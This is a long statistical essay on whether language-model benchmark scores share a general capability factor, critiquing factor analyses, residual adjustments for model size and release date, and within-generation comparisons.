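Burnham acknowledges that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but he takes "Claudiness" as a bit of evidence for the contingent one. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one ability governed everything. (They might still buy it if it also improved other skills.)

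The Claude component is evidence against a purely deep world, in which models could not have profiles. It is weak evidence of how far the real world is from that extreme, because a large general ability combined with some specialised training would produce the same component. The component was also only borderline, and the way Burnham filled in missing scores could have exaggerated it. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, filling in its missing scores from theirs makes the family look more uniform than it is.

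Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) suggests that the pattern is real. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index, and lower on the mathematics index, than expected from their general ECI. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general scores. That would fit the contingent world if Anthropic had begun to invest more in mathematics, but it would also fit a deeper world in which better reasoning eventually carried over.

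Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that models have not trained on it, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. They should correlate in a deep world, because the ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but not in a contingent world, because nobody has done the work for that task. However, outsiders do not know what models saw in training, so they cannot tell what is unusual for them. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models score badly on them, so the unusual tests people hear about may not be typical. Even a strong correlation would leave some doubt, because larger collections of training text may also cover the unusual task better.

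### Factor analyses from 2023 and 2024

Researchers had looked for general factors in language models before Burnham's analysis. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks, with models ranging from the GPT-3 family of 2020 to releases from early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a method that balances fit against simplicity, they identified three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together these factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic".

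This factor model fitted the scores poorly, as the researchers expected with so few AI models. It reached 0.70 on a common measure of fit, where the usual minimum is 0.90. The factors were also correlated with each other, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Models that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, a developer can raise one skill while lowering another, which would be impossible in Burnham's purely deep world.

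Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard, many of them slight variations on one another. Removing entries with nearly identical scores or very similar names left 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. Human cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

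The expected model, with four narrower abilities under a general one as in a standard theory of human intelligence, gave impossible results, including negative variances. A single factor did not fit well either. The final model had a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. It needed extra links between three pairs of similar tests to fit acceptably.

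Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may share a common efficiency in processing information, but leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or learned achievement. They also offer methodological explanations for the high correlations. Some of their tests had thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and the tests covered a narrower range than a full human battery. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Scores on its law and ethics questions correlated at 0.98 with scores on its health questions. Some of that correlation could reflect whether a model can handle multiple-choice exams.

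*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components to predict how models would do on harder tasks. The study analysed 77 openly available base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The researchers interpreted these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. These names can mislead because principal components are uncorrelated by construction. A high score on the "reasoning" component means roughly that a model does better at mathematics and code than its general level would suggest, so a strong model can score low on it.

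Their sample also made a large first component more likely. The 77 models came from 21 families, and a family typically contains models of several sizes. Llama 2, for example, comes with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Because size varied greatly, any ability that improves with size would help make the scores rise together.

### One factor or eight

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use larger and newer samples but have not settled how many factors there are. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports 75% for a single factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of recent models, where one model could appear several times with different reasoning settings,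 and found that the first component explained 79% of the variance.

These percentages add little information beyond the correlations themselves. If every pair among *k* tests correlates at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which is the quantity under the square root in the earlier formula. Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, for which this expression gives 81%.

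Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found many more factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They reported eight, including long-document comprehension, ethical judgement and graduate-level reasoning. They used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any component with more variance than a single test, and required the factors to explain 85% of the total variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many components when the number of tests is close to the number of models. In a table of random numbers the same size as their data, with 60 rows and 44 columns, the largest component would have about three times the variance of a single test, and many others would also meet the rule's threshold. Maimon and colleagues say that eight is a compromise between statistical support, robustness and interpretability, and do not claim it is the only correct number.

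Parallel analysis is stricter, but the number of factors it keeps depends on the sample. Zhu kept one factor from 96 configurations, while Kearns kept five from 4,395 models on a public leaderboard. With thousands of models, random data produce only small components, so even a weak factor exceeds them. Kearns's 19 tests were also less alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 and a low of 0.11, between a test about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

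| Work | Models | Tests | Factors | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Balance of fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | Fit, after other models failed |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
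| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance |

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that many entries in the large leaderboard samples are modified copies or blends of a few base models. A thousand variants of one Llama model contain much less information than a thousand separately built models, so a factor can look more certain than it is, and it may partly describe the traits of one popular model family.

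Hardy and colleagues compared six factor structures on more than 4,000 leaderboard entries. They preferred one with a strong general factor and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks, and found that neither a general factor alone nor six unrelated factors was adequate. As in Burnell and colleagues' study, instruction tuning seemed to affect skills differently. After accounting for the general factor, it was associated with better scores on a test of following instructions and worse scores on a test of reasoning about long stories.

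A weak factor can still improve predictions. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once with a single average and once with three factors, although parallel analysis had supported only one. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, the single average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better on most of the other benchmarks. This advantage held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, which made larger errors overall. A capability index can therefore predict a specific skill well and still leave out useful information that other benchmarks contain.

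Measuring these narrower skills in individual models is harder than detecting them. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three factors to 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions, and names them quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. For each factor, the range of plausible ranks for each of the five top-scoring models includes first place, and many of these ranges span dozens or hundreds of positions. Because the top ranks are so uncertain, a model's score on a narrow factor is weak evidence that it is better at that skill than its general ability would predict.

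Kearns doubts that the general factors in the earlier studies were abilities and argues that they were mostly proxies for model size. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at 0.54 with the parameter count, or 0.62 by rank. Size clearly mattered, but a linear relation with it explains only 49% of the variation in the first factor and 29% in the second (the squares of 0.70 and 0.54). Better data and training methods could account for the rest, as could a general ability.

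## Residual analyses: subtracting model size, compute and release date

If general factors are mostly proxies for model size, as Kearns argues, subtracting the effect of size should remove most of the correlation between tests. A residual analysis checks this by fitting a line or curve that predicts each test score from an input, such as parameter count, training compute or release date. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Suppose models with 7 billion parameters typically score 50% on a logic test and 40% on a history test. A model of that size that scores 58% and 47% has residuals of +8 and +7. The analyst then correlates the residuals across models or runs a factor analysis on them. If models that score higher than predicted in logic also tend to do so in history, parameter count can't be the only thing connecting the two tests.

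Subtracting a straight-line fit on an input such as release date lowers the covariance of two standardised tests by the product of their correlations with that input, as in the partial correlation formula. Zhu describes the two extremes. Subtracting release date would make the general factor collapse if it were only a shared time trend, and would leave it unchanged if it had nothing to do with time.

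### Subtracting model size

Kearns's 4,395 open models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Their 19 tests were subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-curve that predicts a model's score *B* from the logarithm of its parameter count *n*:

$$B = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\log n-\beta)}}$$

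Here *c* is the score expected from guessing, such as 50% with two options. The difficulty *β* sets how large a model must be before its score starts to climb, and *α* sets how steeply it climbs. Size explained only 12% of the variation on the logic puzzle about liars, but 52% on a humour test called Ruin Names.

After Kearns subtracted these curves, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. The first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. Subtask scores were still moderately correlated among models of the same size.

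The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 understates the importance of size, because subtracting an input shrinks the variance of each score as well as the covariance between scores. Suppose size explained 31% of the variance in every subtask, within the range Kearns found. The covariance would fall from 0.64 to 0.33 and each variance from 1 to 0.69, giving a correlation of 0.33 / 0.69, or 0.48. On this rough calculation, size accounts for nearly half of the original covariance, although the correlation falls by only a quarter.

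Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which extends ordinary factor analysis by adding an arrow from parameter count to each capability, so the capabilities mediate the effect of size on the scores. He also transformed the scores to undo the S-curve, so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%.

A plain factor analysis of the raw scores produced one factor with 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. The structured model split it into several smaller ones, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory proxy for scale. But he also fitted a version with the transformed scores and no arrow from size:

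| Scores | Does the model include size? | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% | 36% |

Transforming the scores broke up the dominant factor, and adding model size then changed almost nothing. The structured model's three main factors still depend on size, which explains 38%, 55% and 42% of their variation. We'd expect this if size causes capabilities, and it doesn't make the capabilities illusory. Two measures of fit that penalise complexity favoured including size, while several others favoured leaving it out. Kearns warns that the model is observational and can't establish causation.

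Parameter count also doesn't capture differences in training data, algorithms and architecture. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that size and release date correlated most strongly with benchmark scores. It notes that release date partly reflects growth in training text, from 1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) for the first LLaMA model to roughly 15 trillion for models released in 2024. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so two models with 8 billion parameters could differ fifteenfold in compute but have the same predicted score in Kearns's analysis. Developers have also improved performance per parameter through better data, algorithms and architecture, as *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes.

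These improvements have affected some skills more than others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After subtracting the effect of size, it found that accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under the trend proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs*, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. On reasoning benchmarks, however, newer models outperformed older models of the same size.

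Parameter count is therefore a good control for factual recall but a poor one for reasoning. Two reasoning tests may still correlate after its effect is subtracted, because both improved with newer training methods. A reasoning test and a factual test may correlate much less, and this difference could look like evidence of a separate reasoning ability. Many of Kearns's subtasks involve reasoning, so part of the remaining 0.48 probably comes from improvements that parameter count doesn't capture.

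### Subtracting release date

Parameter counts for leading models are often secret, so studies of these models subtract release date instead. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted a straight line to scores against release date for each of five benchmarks, using the 19 models with complete scores. The slopes ranged from 9 points a year on the general-knowledge test MMLU to 34 on the competition-mathematics test MATH. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores.

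After the subtraction, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive and averaged 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. It fell similarly, from 93% to 81%, for four benchmarks and 22 models.

The paper compares the average correlation of 0.71 after the subtraction with 0.82 before it, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks, which doesn't include GPQA Diamond. The earlier average for the five benchmarks can be calculated from their first component's share, which was 90%. By the earlier formula, that share is (1 + 4*r*)/5, so *r* is 0.875. This is exact only when all the correlations are equal, but the five loadings are between 0.44 and 0.46, so it should be very close. The same formula turns 0.71 into 77%, as the paper reports. The average correlation therefore fell from about 0.88 to 0.71, about one and a half times the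 fall in the paper's comparison.

Date also accounts for more of the original covariance than the fall from 90% to 77% suggests. If date explained 57% of the variance in each benchmark, removing date would reduce the covariance from 0.875 to 0.305 and each variance from 1 to 0.43, which gives the observed correlation of 0.71. About two thirds of the original covariance would then be part of the time trend.

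The paper describes the 90% as genuine shared structure plus "temporal inflation" and treats the 77% as what is left without the inflation, but the part that moves with date may include real gains in general ability. The residuals may also include shared inputs that date misses. GPT-4, for example, probably beat its predicted scores on all five benchmarks, while the later but far weaker Llama 2 70B Chat fell short. Two such models are enough to raise every residual correlation, whether or not GPT-4's advantage came from a single ability. With only 19 models, a 95% confidence interval for one residual correlation of 0.71 would run from about 0.36 to 0.88, even if the models were independent.

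Zhu used a larger and newer sample of 96 configurations from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Zhu measured the leading factor's share of the common variance in a three-factor solution, because a single factor would account for all of it by definition. Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor's scores. After Zhu subtracted a straight-line date trend from every benchmark, the leading factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

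That is a drop of 14.9 points, just short of the 15 that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial date effect, so Zhu reported the test as failed. Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns's results, thinking they showed that correcting for scale cut the dominant factor from 72% to 41%. Zhu later acknowledged the error but did not change the threshold.

The uncertainty in the drop matters far more than the missing tenth of a point. Zhu estimated it by repeatedly resampling the 96 configurations with replacement and recalculating the drop each time. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with a very large drop and with a small rise.

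Other analysis choices change the leading factor's share by as much as adjusting for date does. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the sample shrank from 96 to 89, but the share before the date adjustment rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the drop after it grew to 24.1 points. Using ranks instead of scores raised the unadjusted share to 94.5%. Zhu notes that the fitting method only weakly determines the direction of the leading factor in these data, which may be why its share is so unstable. Parallel analysis supported exactly one factor both before and after the date adjustment, which is a sturdier finding.

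### Separating date from compute

Zhu also had training compute estimates for 58 models. Subtracting date alone lowered the leading factor's share by 16.5 points, but subtracting both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu attributes this to later models also being larger, so that date and compute split the variance they both explain. That would explain why adding compute makes little difference, but not why it makes the drop smaller.

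The smaller drop is possible because the share is a ratio. Suppose that after subtracting date, the leading factor has 6 units of variance and the other factors have 4 in total, for a share of 60%. If subtracting compute then removes 1 unit from the leading factor and 2 from the others, the share rises to 71%, even though both amounts have fallen. Zhu's result therefore doesn't show that compute is unimportant after date has been subtracted.

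The overlap between release date and compute makes it hard to tell which of them was responsible, but it causes no trouble for an analyst who only wants to subtract both. If date and the logarithm of compute correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each one's estimated effect is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Separating their effects requires models that break the usual pattern, such as old models with a lot of compute and new ones with little.

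*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates separate effects of compute, release period and developer on benchmark errors. It uses figures for training text collected by hand from developers' pages and papers, a search that found few for large proprietary models. It also excludes reasoning models because its data did not include the compute they use while answering. Compute is therefore a usable control mainly for open and older models, but forecasts from a capability index mostly concern new proprietary ones.

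### Subtracting the index itself

Another kind of analysis subtracts the general factor from each score and correlates what remains. These residuals show whether a model is better at one test than at the others, whereas residuals from release date show whether models that score higher than expected for their date on one test also do so on another.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applied a residual analysis to its five benchmarks. Seven of the ten residual correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. The paper takes the negative correlations as evidence that models gain some capabilities at the expense of others.

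However, the subtraction itself produces an average of about −0.25. When five standardised tests have equal loadings, subtracting the first component amounts to subtracting each model's own average. A model with standardised scores of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1 has an average of 1, and its residuals are +1, 0, 0, −1 and 0. They sum to zero, as they must for every model. Since a sum that never changes has no variance, and the five residuals form 20 ordered pairs,

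$$5 \times \text{average variance} + 20 \times \text{average covariance} = 0$$

The average covariance is therefore minus a quarter of the average variance, so if the residuals have similar variances, their average correlation is about −0.25. Five tests whose scores consisted of one general ability plus unrelated noise would give the same result, even without any trade-offs.

The same pairs of benchmarks look very different after the two kinds of subtraction:

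| Benchmarks | Correlation after subtracting date | Correlation after subtracting the first component |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | 0.47 | −0.80 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.71 | −0.24 |

Models that did unusually well on GSM8K for their release date also tended to do unusually well on GPQA Diamond. The −0.80 correlation means only that models with high GSM8K scores relative to their own average tended to have low GPQA Diamond scores relative to that average. A developer could produce that pattern by improving both skills at different speeds.

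Correlations far above −0.25 are more informative. GSM8K correlates with HumanEval, a programming test, and MATH correlates with GPQA Diamond under both methods, so these benchmarks probably form two loose groups. The same caution about signs applies to Burnham's "Claudiness" component. Any component after one with only positive weights must have some negative weights, so the negative weights on mathematics don't by themselves show that Anthropic gave up mathematical skill to get better coding agents.

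The artefact shrinks as the number of tests grows. For *k* equally loaded tests, the average forced correlation is −1/(*k* − 1), which is only −0.02 for 59 benchmarks. An index that excludes a skill test has no forced negative correlation with it.

Neuroscientists have argued about the same problem for years. Brain-imaging studies often subtract the average signal of the whole brain before measuring how strongly different regions are connected. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013), in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, found that the subtraction introduces negative correlations and changes which pairs of regions look most strongly connected. According to *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, a landmark 2005 study described two large brain networks with opposed activity but did not address the effect of the subtraction, and two 2009 papers gave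 opposite advice on whether to use the method.

### How much a crude proxy leaves behind

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use simulated data for 120 summer days to show how misleading a rough proxy can be. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, and the two correlate at 0.49. Subtracting the recorded temperature brings the correlation to −0.02. If the analyst instead subtracts people's ratings of how hot the day felt, and 40% of the variation in those ratings reflects the temperature, the correlation is still 0.33. The false connection was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

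A larger sample makes this problem worse because it gives the analyst more power to detect whatever the crude proxy failed to remove. With the 4,395 models in Kearns's sample, even a small leftover effect of training data would be highly statistically significant.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that include the reliability of the proxy, or that work out how reliable it would have to be for a conclusion to hold. We can do the second with the results above. Assume there is no shared ability and that one combined input produces the whole correlation between tests. The squared correlation between the proxy and this true input must then be

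$$\rho^2 = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}\,(1 - r_{\text{after}})}$$

| Work | Proxy | Correlation before | Correlation after | Implied correlation of proxy with true input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Parameter count | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | Release date | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Shared inputs alone could therefore explain the entire residual correlation in Kearns's data if parameter count correlated with the true input at about 0.7. That seems quite possible, because models of the same size are trained on very different amounts of text. For release date the figure is about 0.8, which also seems possible in a sample that includes both GPT-4 and the later Llama 2. These rough calculations treat all tests alike. They show that the residual correlations are too weak to rule out shared inputs as the whole explanation, but not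 that general ability is absent.

### When subtracting removes the ability

Subtracting an input can also remove too much. When controlling for a variable makes an estimate worse, epidemiologists call it over-adjustment. In AI models, the risk depends on what the analyst wants to know. If compute causes most of the differences in general ability between models, subtracting it discards most of the evidence that planning and the index rely on the same ability. In the earlier case, where the input fully determines the ability, subtracting the input discards all of that evidence.

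Subtracting the index would be a mistake when estimating how much compute improves planning, because the index would measure a mediator of compute's effect. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not always towards the null* that if the whole effect passes through one mediator, the estimate after controlling for it is exactly zero.

Smit and colleagues show that this kind of mistake can exaggerate or reverse an effect, not only shrink it as people often assume. In their simulated example, education lowers breast cancer risk by making women less likely to smoke, but raises it through other paths. Overall, the risk is 2 percentage points higher for highly educated women. Controlling for smoking removes the protective path and raises the estimated difference to 13 points.

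A similar reversal could happen with a skill that developers try to suppress. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a stealth score by raising general ability, but developers of larger models also do more safety training, which takes off 3 points. The score rises by 2 points overall. An analyst who subtracts the index would see only the 3-point loss and might conclude that larger models are less stealthy.

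The analyst can't determine from the data which situation applies. In an example from *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, sodium intake could either affect both energy intake and blood pressure or mediate the effect of energy intake on blood pressure. In either case, the researcher would see the same correlations and run the same statistical test.

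Release date could also be partly an effect of the scores, because a developer might delay a model until its benchmark results look good enough. Controlling for a variable that two others both affect can create a correlation between them or distort an existing one.

### Straight lines through curved trends

Both *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and Zhu subtracted straight lines, although benchmark scores tend to follow S-curves over time. If the trend is curved, a straight line leaves some of it in the residuals. The invented scores below depend on the year and nothing else:

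| Year | Test A | Test B | Test C | A minus its line | B minus its line | C minus its line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 5 | −9 | −7 | +8 |
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 10 | +5 | +4.5 | −3 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 20 | +9 | +6 | −9 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 40 | +3 | +2.5 | −5 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 70 | −8 | −6 | +9 |

A and B are easier tests whose scores level off, while C is a hard test whose scores rise sharply only late. The residuals from the best straight-line fits correlate at almost exactly 1 for A and B, and at −0.98 for A and C. A curve fitted to each test would leave no residuals, so these correlations are not evidence that A and B share an ability or that C competes with it.

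Kearns reduced this problem by fitting S-curves to model size. Zhu acknowledges not repeating the date adjustment with a curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that an S-curve fit the best models' progress on GPQA Diamond much better than a straight line, but still used a straight line to subtract the effect of release date.

Real data are noisier than this example, but the same distortion may affect the paper's two groups of benchmarks, "reasoning" and "execution". Later models had little room to improve on GPT-4's GSM8K score, while most of the gains on GPQA Diamond came after GPT-4. These two tests had the lowest correlation after the date adjustment, at 0.47. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from how hard the tests are rather than the kind of thinking they require.

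## Comparisons within one generation or one model family

A within-generation analysis compares only models released within a few months of each other, so it avoids the errors caused by subtracting a trend line with the wrong shape. If planning scores and the ECI still correlate among those models, the passage of time can't be the main reason. A within-family analysis similarly controls for the training recipe by comparing fine-tuned versions of one base model, or different sizes of one model line.

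Each kind of comparison holds some shared inputs roughly constant and leaves others free:

| Models compared | Roughly constant | Still free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Released within a few months | Date, widely known algorithms | Compute, data quality, developer effort |
| Different sizes in one family | Recipe, sources of training text | Compute |
| Fine-tuned versions of one base model | The base model's compute and data | Fine-tuning data, skill and effort |
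| Similar sizes, different developers | Size | Data, recipe, developer effort |

Any input in the last column can still act as a common cause. For example, when a developer releases a large model and a cheap one on the same day, it has usually used far more compute on the large one, which will probably do better at both planning and mathematics.

### Mixed ages in research on ageing

Psychologists who study ageing faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They often tested people of widely different ages once each, and found that age-related differences in one ability overlapped heavily with those in others. Many took this as a sign of a common cause of ageing. Hofer and Sliwinski (2001), in *Understanding ageing*, argued that such samples can't support that inference. If the average person becomes slower and more forgetful with age, speed and memory will correlate across a sample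 aged 20 to 90, even if the people who slow down fastest are not the ones whose memory declines fastest.

Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman (2006), in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data*, named this "mean-induced association" and demonstrated it with algebra and a simulation. A formula in Lindenberger, von Oertzen and colleagues (2011), *Cross-Sectional Age Variance Extraction*, shows where it comes from. Suppose that the ages in a sample are spread evenly over some range. Each person has a starting level *I* on each of two abilities, *X* and *Y*, and changes by an amount *S* over the whole range, at a steady rate. The covariance between the two abilities is then

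$$\textrm{cov}(I_X, I_Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\textrm{cov}(I_X, S_Y) + \textrm{cov}(I_Y, S_X)\right] + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\textrm{cov}(S_X, S_Y) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,\mu_X \mu_Y$$

where the two *μ*s are the average changes. All the terms but the last describe connections between individuals' levels and rates of change. The last needs no such connection, only that both averages move.

Suppose people's starting levels on the two abilities are unrelated and each have a variance of 100, and everyone loses 40 points on each ability over the age range. The last term is 1,600/12, or about 133, and each ability has a variance of about 233, so the correlation is 0.57. In a group that covers a tenth of the age range, people lose only 4 points on each ability and the correlation falls to 0.01.

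Hofer and Sliwinski therefore suggested reanalysing existing studies one narrow age group at a time, although they thought that following the same people over time would give much stronger evidence. Other researchers mostly accepted the criticism but disagreed about how widely it applied. Anstey, in *The interpretation of shared age-related variance among factors in cross-sectional cognitive aging*, applied it only to studies that look for underlying processes of ageing, and called for ways to estimate the size of the bias. Li and Schmiedek (2002), in *Age is not necessarily aging*, agreed with the main point and added two more confounders. People born in different decades differ for reasons other than age, such as schooling, and the oldest participants are those who survived. The 2023 models that evaluators still test are a similarly selected group.

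Lindenberger and colleagues criticized the related practice of estimating how much of the age difference in one ability another ability could account for. For example, if older people reason less well, but the gap disappears among people with equal mental speed, slowing might seem to cause the decline in reasoning. Using values typical of adult cognition, they found that one ability could appear to account for 77% to 100% of the age differences in the other even when individual changes in the two were assumed to be uncorrelated. A figure of 100% was compatible with any correlation between the changes, from −1 to 1.

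Even if the ECI accounted for the entire rise in a planning score between 2023 and 2026, that would not show that a developer whose ECI rises unusually fast also makes unusually fast progress on planning. An analyst would have to track individual developers from release to release to find out. Because a released model does not change after release, this is the nearest equivalent to following a person over time.

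Tucker-Drob and Salthouse (2008), in *Adult Age Trends in the Relations Among Cognitive Abilities*, give an idea of how much data a comparison of narrow groups needs. They divided 2,227 adults aged 24 to 91 into seven age groups, each spanning about ten years, the smallest of which had 135 people. Each contributing study gave participants 14 to 16 tests, three or four for each of five abilities. The researchers also checked that people of different ages were about equally unrepresentative of the general population. They then tested for a trend across all seven groups, rather than comparing only two, to see whether abilities become more closely related in old age, as some theories predicted. They found no systematic increase.

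### One period of AI development at a time

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* asks a similar question about AI models with far fewer subjects. It splits its models into four periods and runs a separate principal component analysis for each, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
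| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The "rise and fall" of the title refers to these shares. The paper's explanation is that until early 2024 every developer took the same approach of larger networks and more data, so all skills improved together, and that developers then began to specialise. Pooling the models would hide this change. When the paper adds models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stays above 90% throughout, because the wide gap between early and late models accounts for most of the variation.

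The 64% is almost no evidence of a change. With four models and four unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average. Four points span at most three dimensions, so at most three components share the variance, and chance alone makes one of them large. Even with seven models, the first component's share reached 64% or more in one in twenty of the paper's shuffled datasets. A correlation of 0.43 across four models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.98. The paper notes that four models leave no degrees of freedom for a significance test, and calls the apparent second factor in this period a descriptive observation.

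The fall from 92% to 80% is based on only slightly more data. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven models has an interval from −0.05 to 0.96. The paper also reports that the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 after subtracting each period's first component, which it attributes to specialisation. Both figures come from seven models, and their intervals also overlap.

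*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that a time trend can't explain the decline, since there is almost no trend among models within a six-month period. But only the later period lasted six months, while the earlier one lasted thirteen. The paper gives a trend of 34 points a year for MATH, which adds about 37 points over thirteen months and 17 over six. Neither increase is negligible, and the larger one would make scores correlate more strongly in the earlier period.

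With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the later period's share is 77%, the same as for all 19 models after subtracting release date. According to the paper, the two figures agree because both methods remove the trend, but the later period has only seven models, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

A better-supported finding is that the first component is larger than expected by chance in both middle periods. The paper calls this its strongest evidence against a purely statistical general factor. But the shuffling check rules out only the possibility that the tests are unrelated. The period with the 92% share also includes both GPT-4 and the far weaker Llama 2 70B Chat, the same pair that could have inflated the correlations left after subtracting release date.

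### Narrow ranges and small samples

The fall in a correlation when the models in a sample are too similar, as with Fiction.liveBench, is called range restriction. It could explain the whole drop in the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.73. At 0.90, the variance that two tests share is nine times the variance specific to each. At 0.73, it is 2.7 times. If the specific part stayed constant, the standard deviation of the shared part needed to shrink to 55% of its earlier value. The window shrank to 46% of its earlier length. If the shared variation came entirely from the time trend, the shorter window alone would have lowered the correlation to 0.66. (Some of it came from differences in size and spending between models of the same date, so the real effect was probably smaller.)

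Ceiling effects also restrict the range of scores. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one. As models' scores bunch together near the top of a test, their ranking depends more on chance and faulty questions.

For models chosen because their index scores fall in a narrow band, a standard formula gives the expected correlation:

$$r_{\textrm{narrow}} = \frac{u\, r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

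Here *r* is the correlation in the full sample and *u* is the narrow sample's standard deviation on the index divided by the full sample's. If *r* is 0.80 and *u* is 1/3, we'd expect a correlation of only 0.41 in the narrow sample, even though the relation between the skill and the index is the same. A within-generation correlation of 0.41 is therefore not evidence that a pooled correlation of 0.80 was spurious.

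Analysts can invert the formula to correct for a narrow range, but this estimates the correlation across the full spread of models, which is the pooled correlation that the within-generation analysis was meant to avoid. Comparing slopes, meaning the change in skill score per point of the index, is more useful. Selecting models from a narrow band of the index weakens the correlation but should leave the slope about the same. If planning scores rise by two points per ECI point across generations, but by only half a point among models of one generation, inputs that differ between generations probably account for much of the pooled relation. Errors in the index also flatten the slope, especially when the models' true index values are close together, so analysts would need to estimate those errors first.

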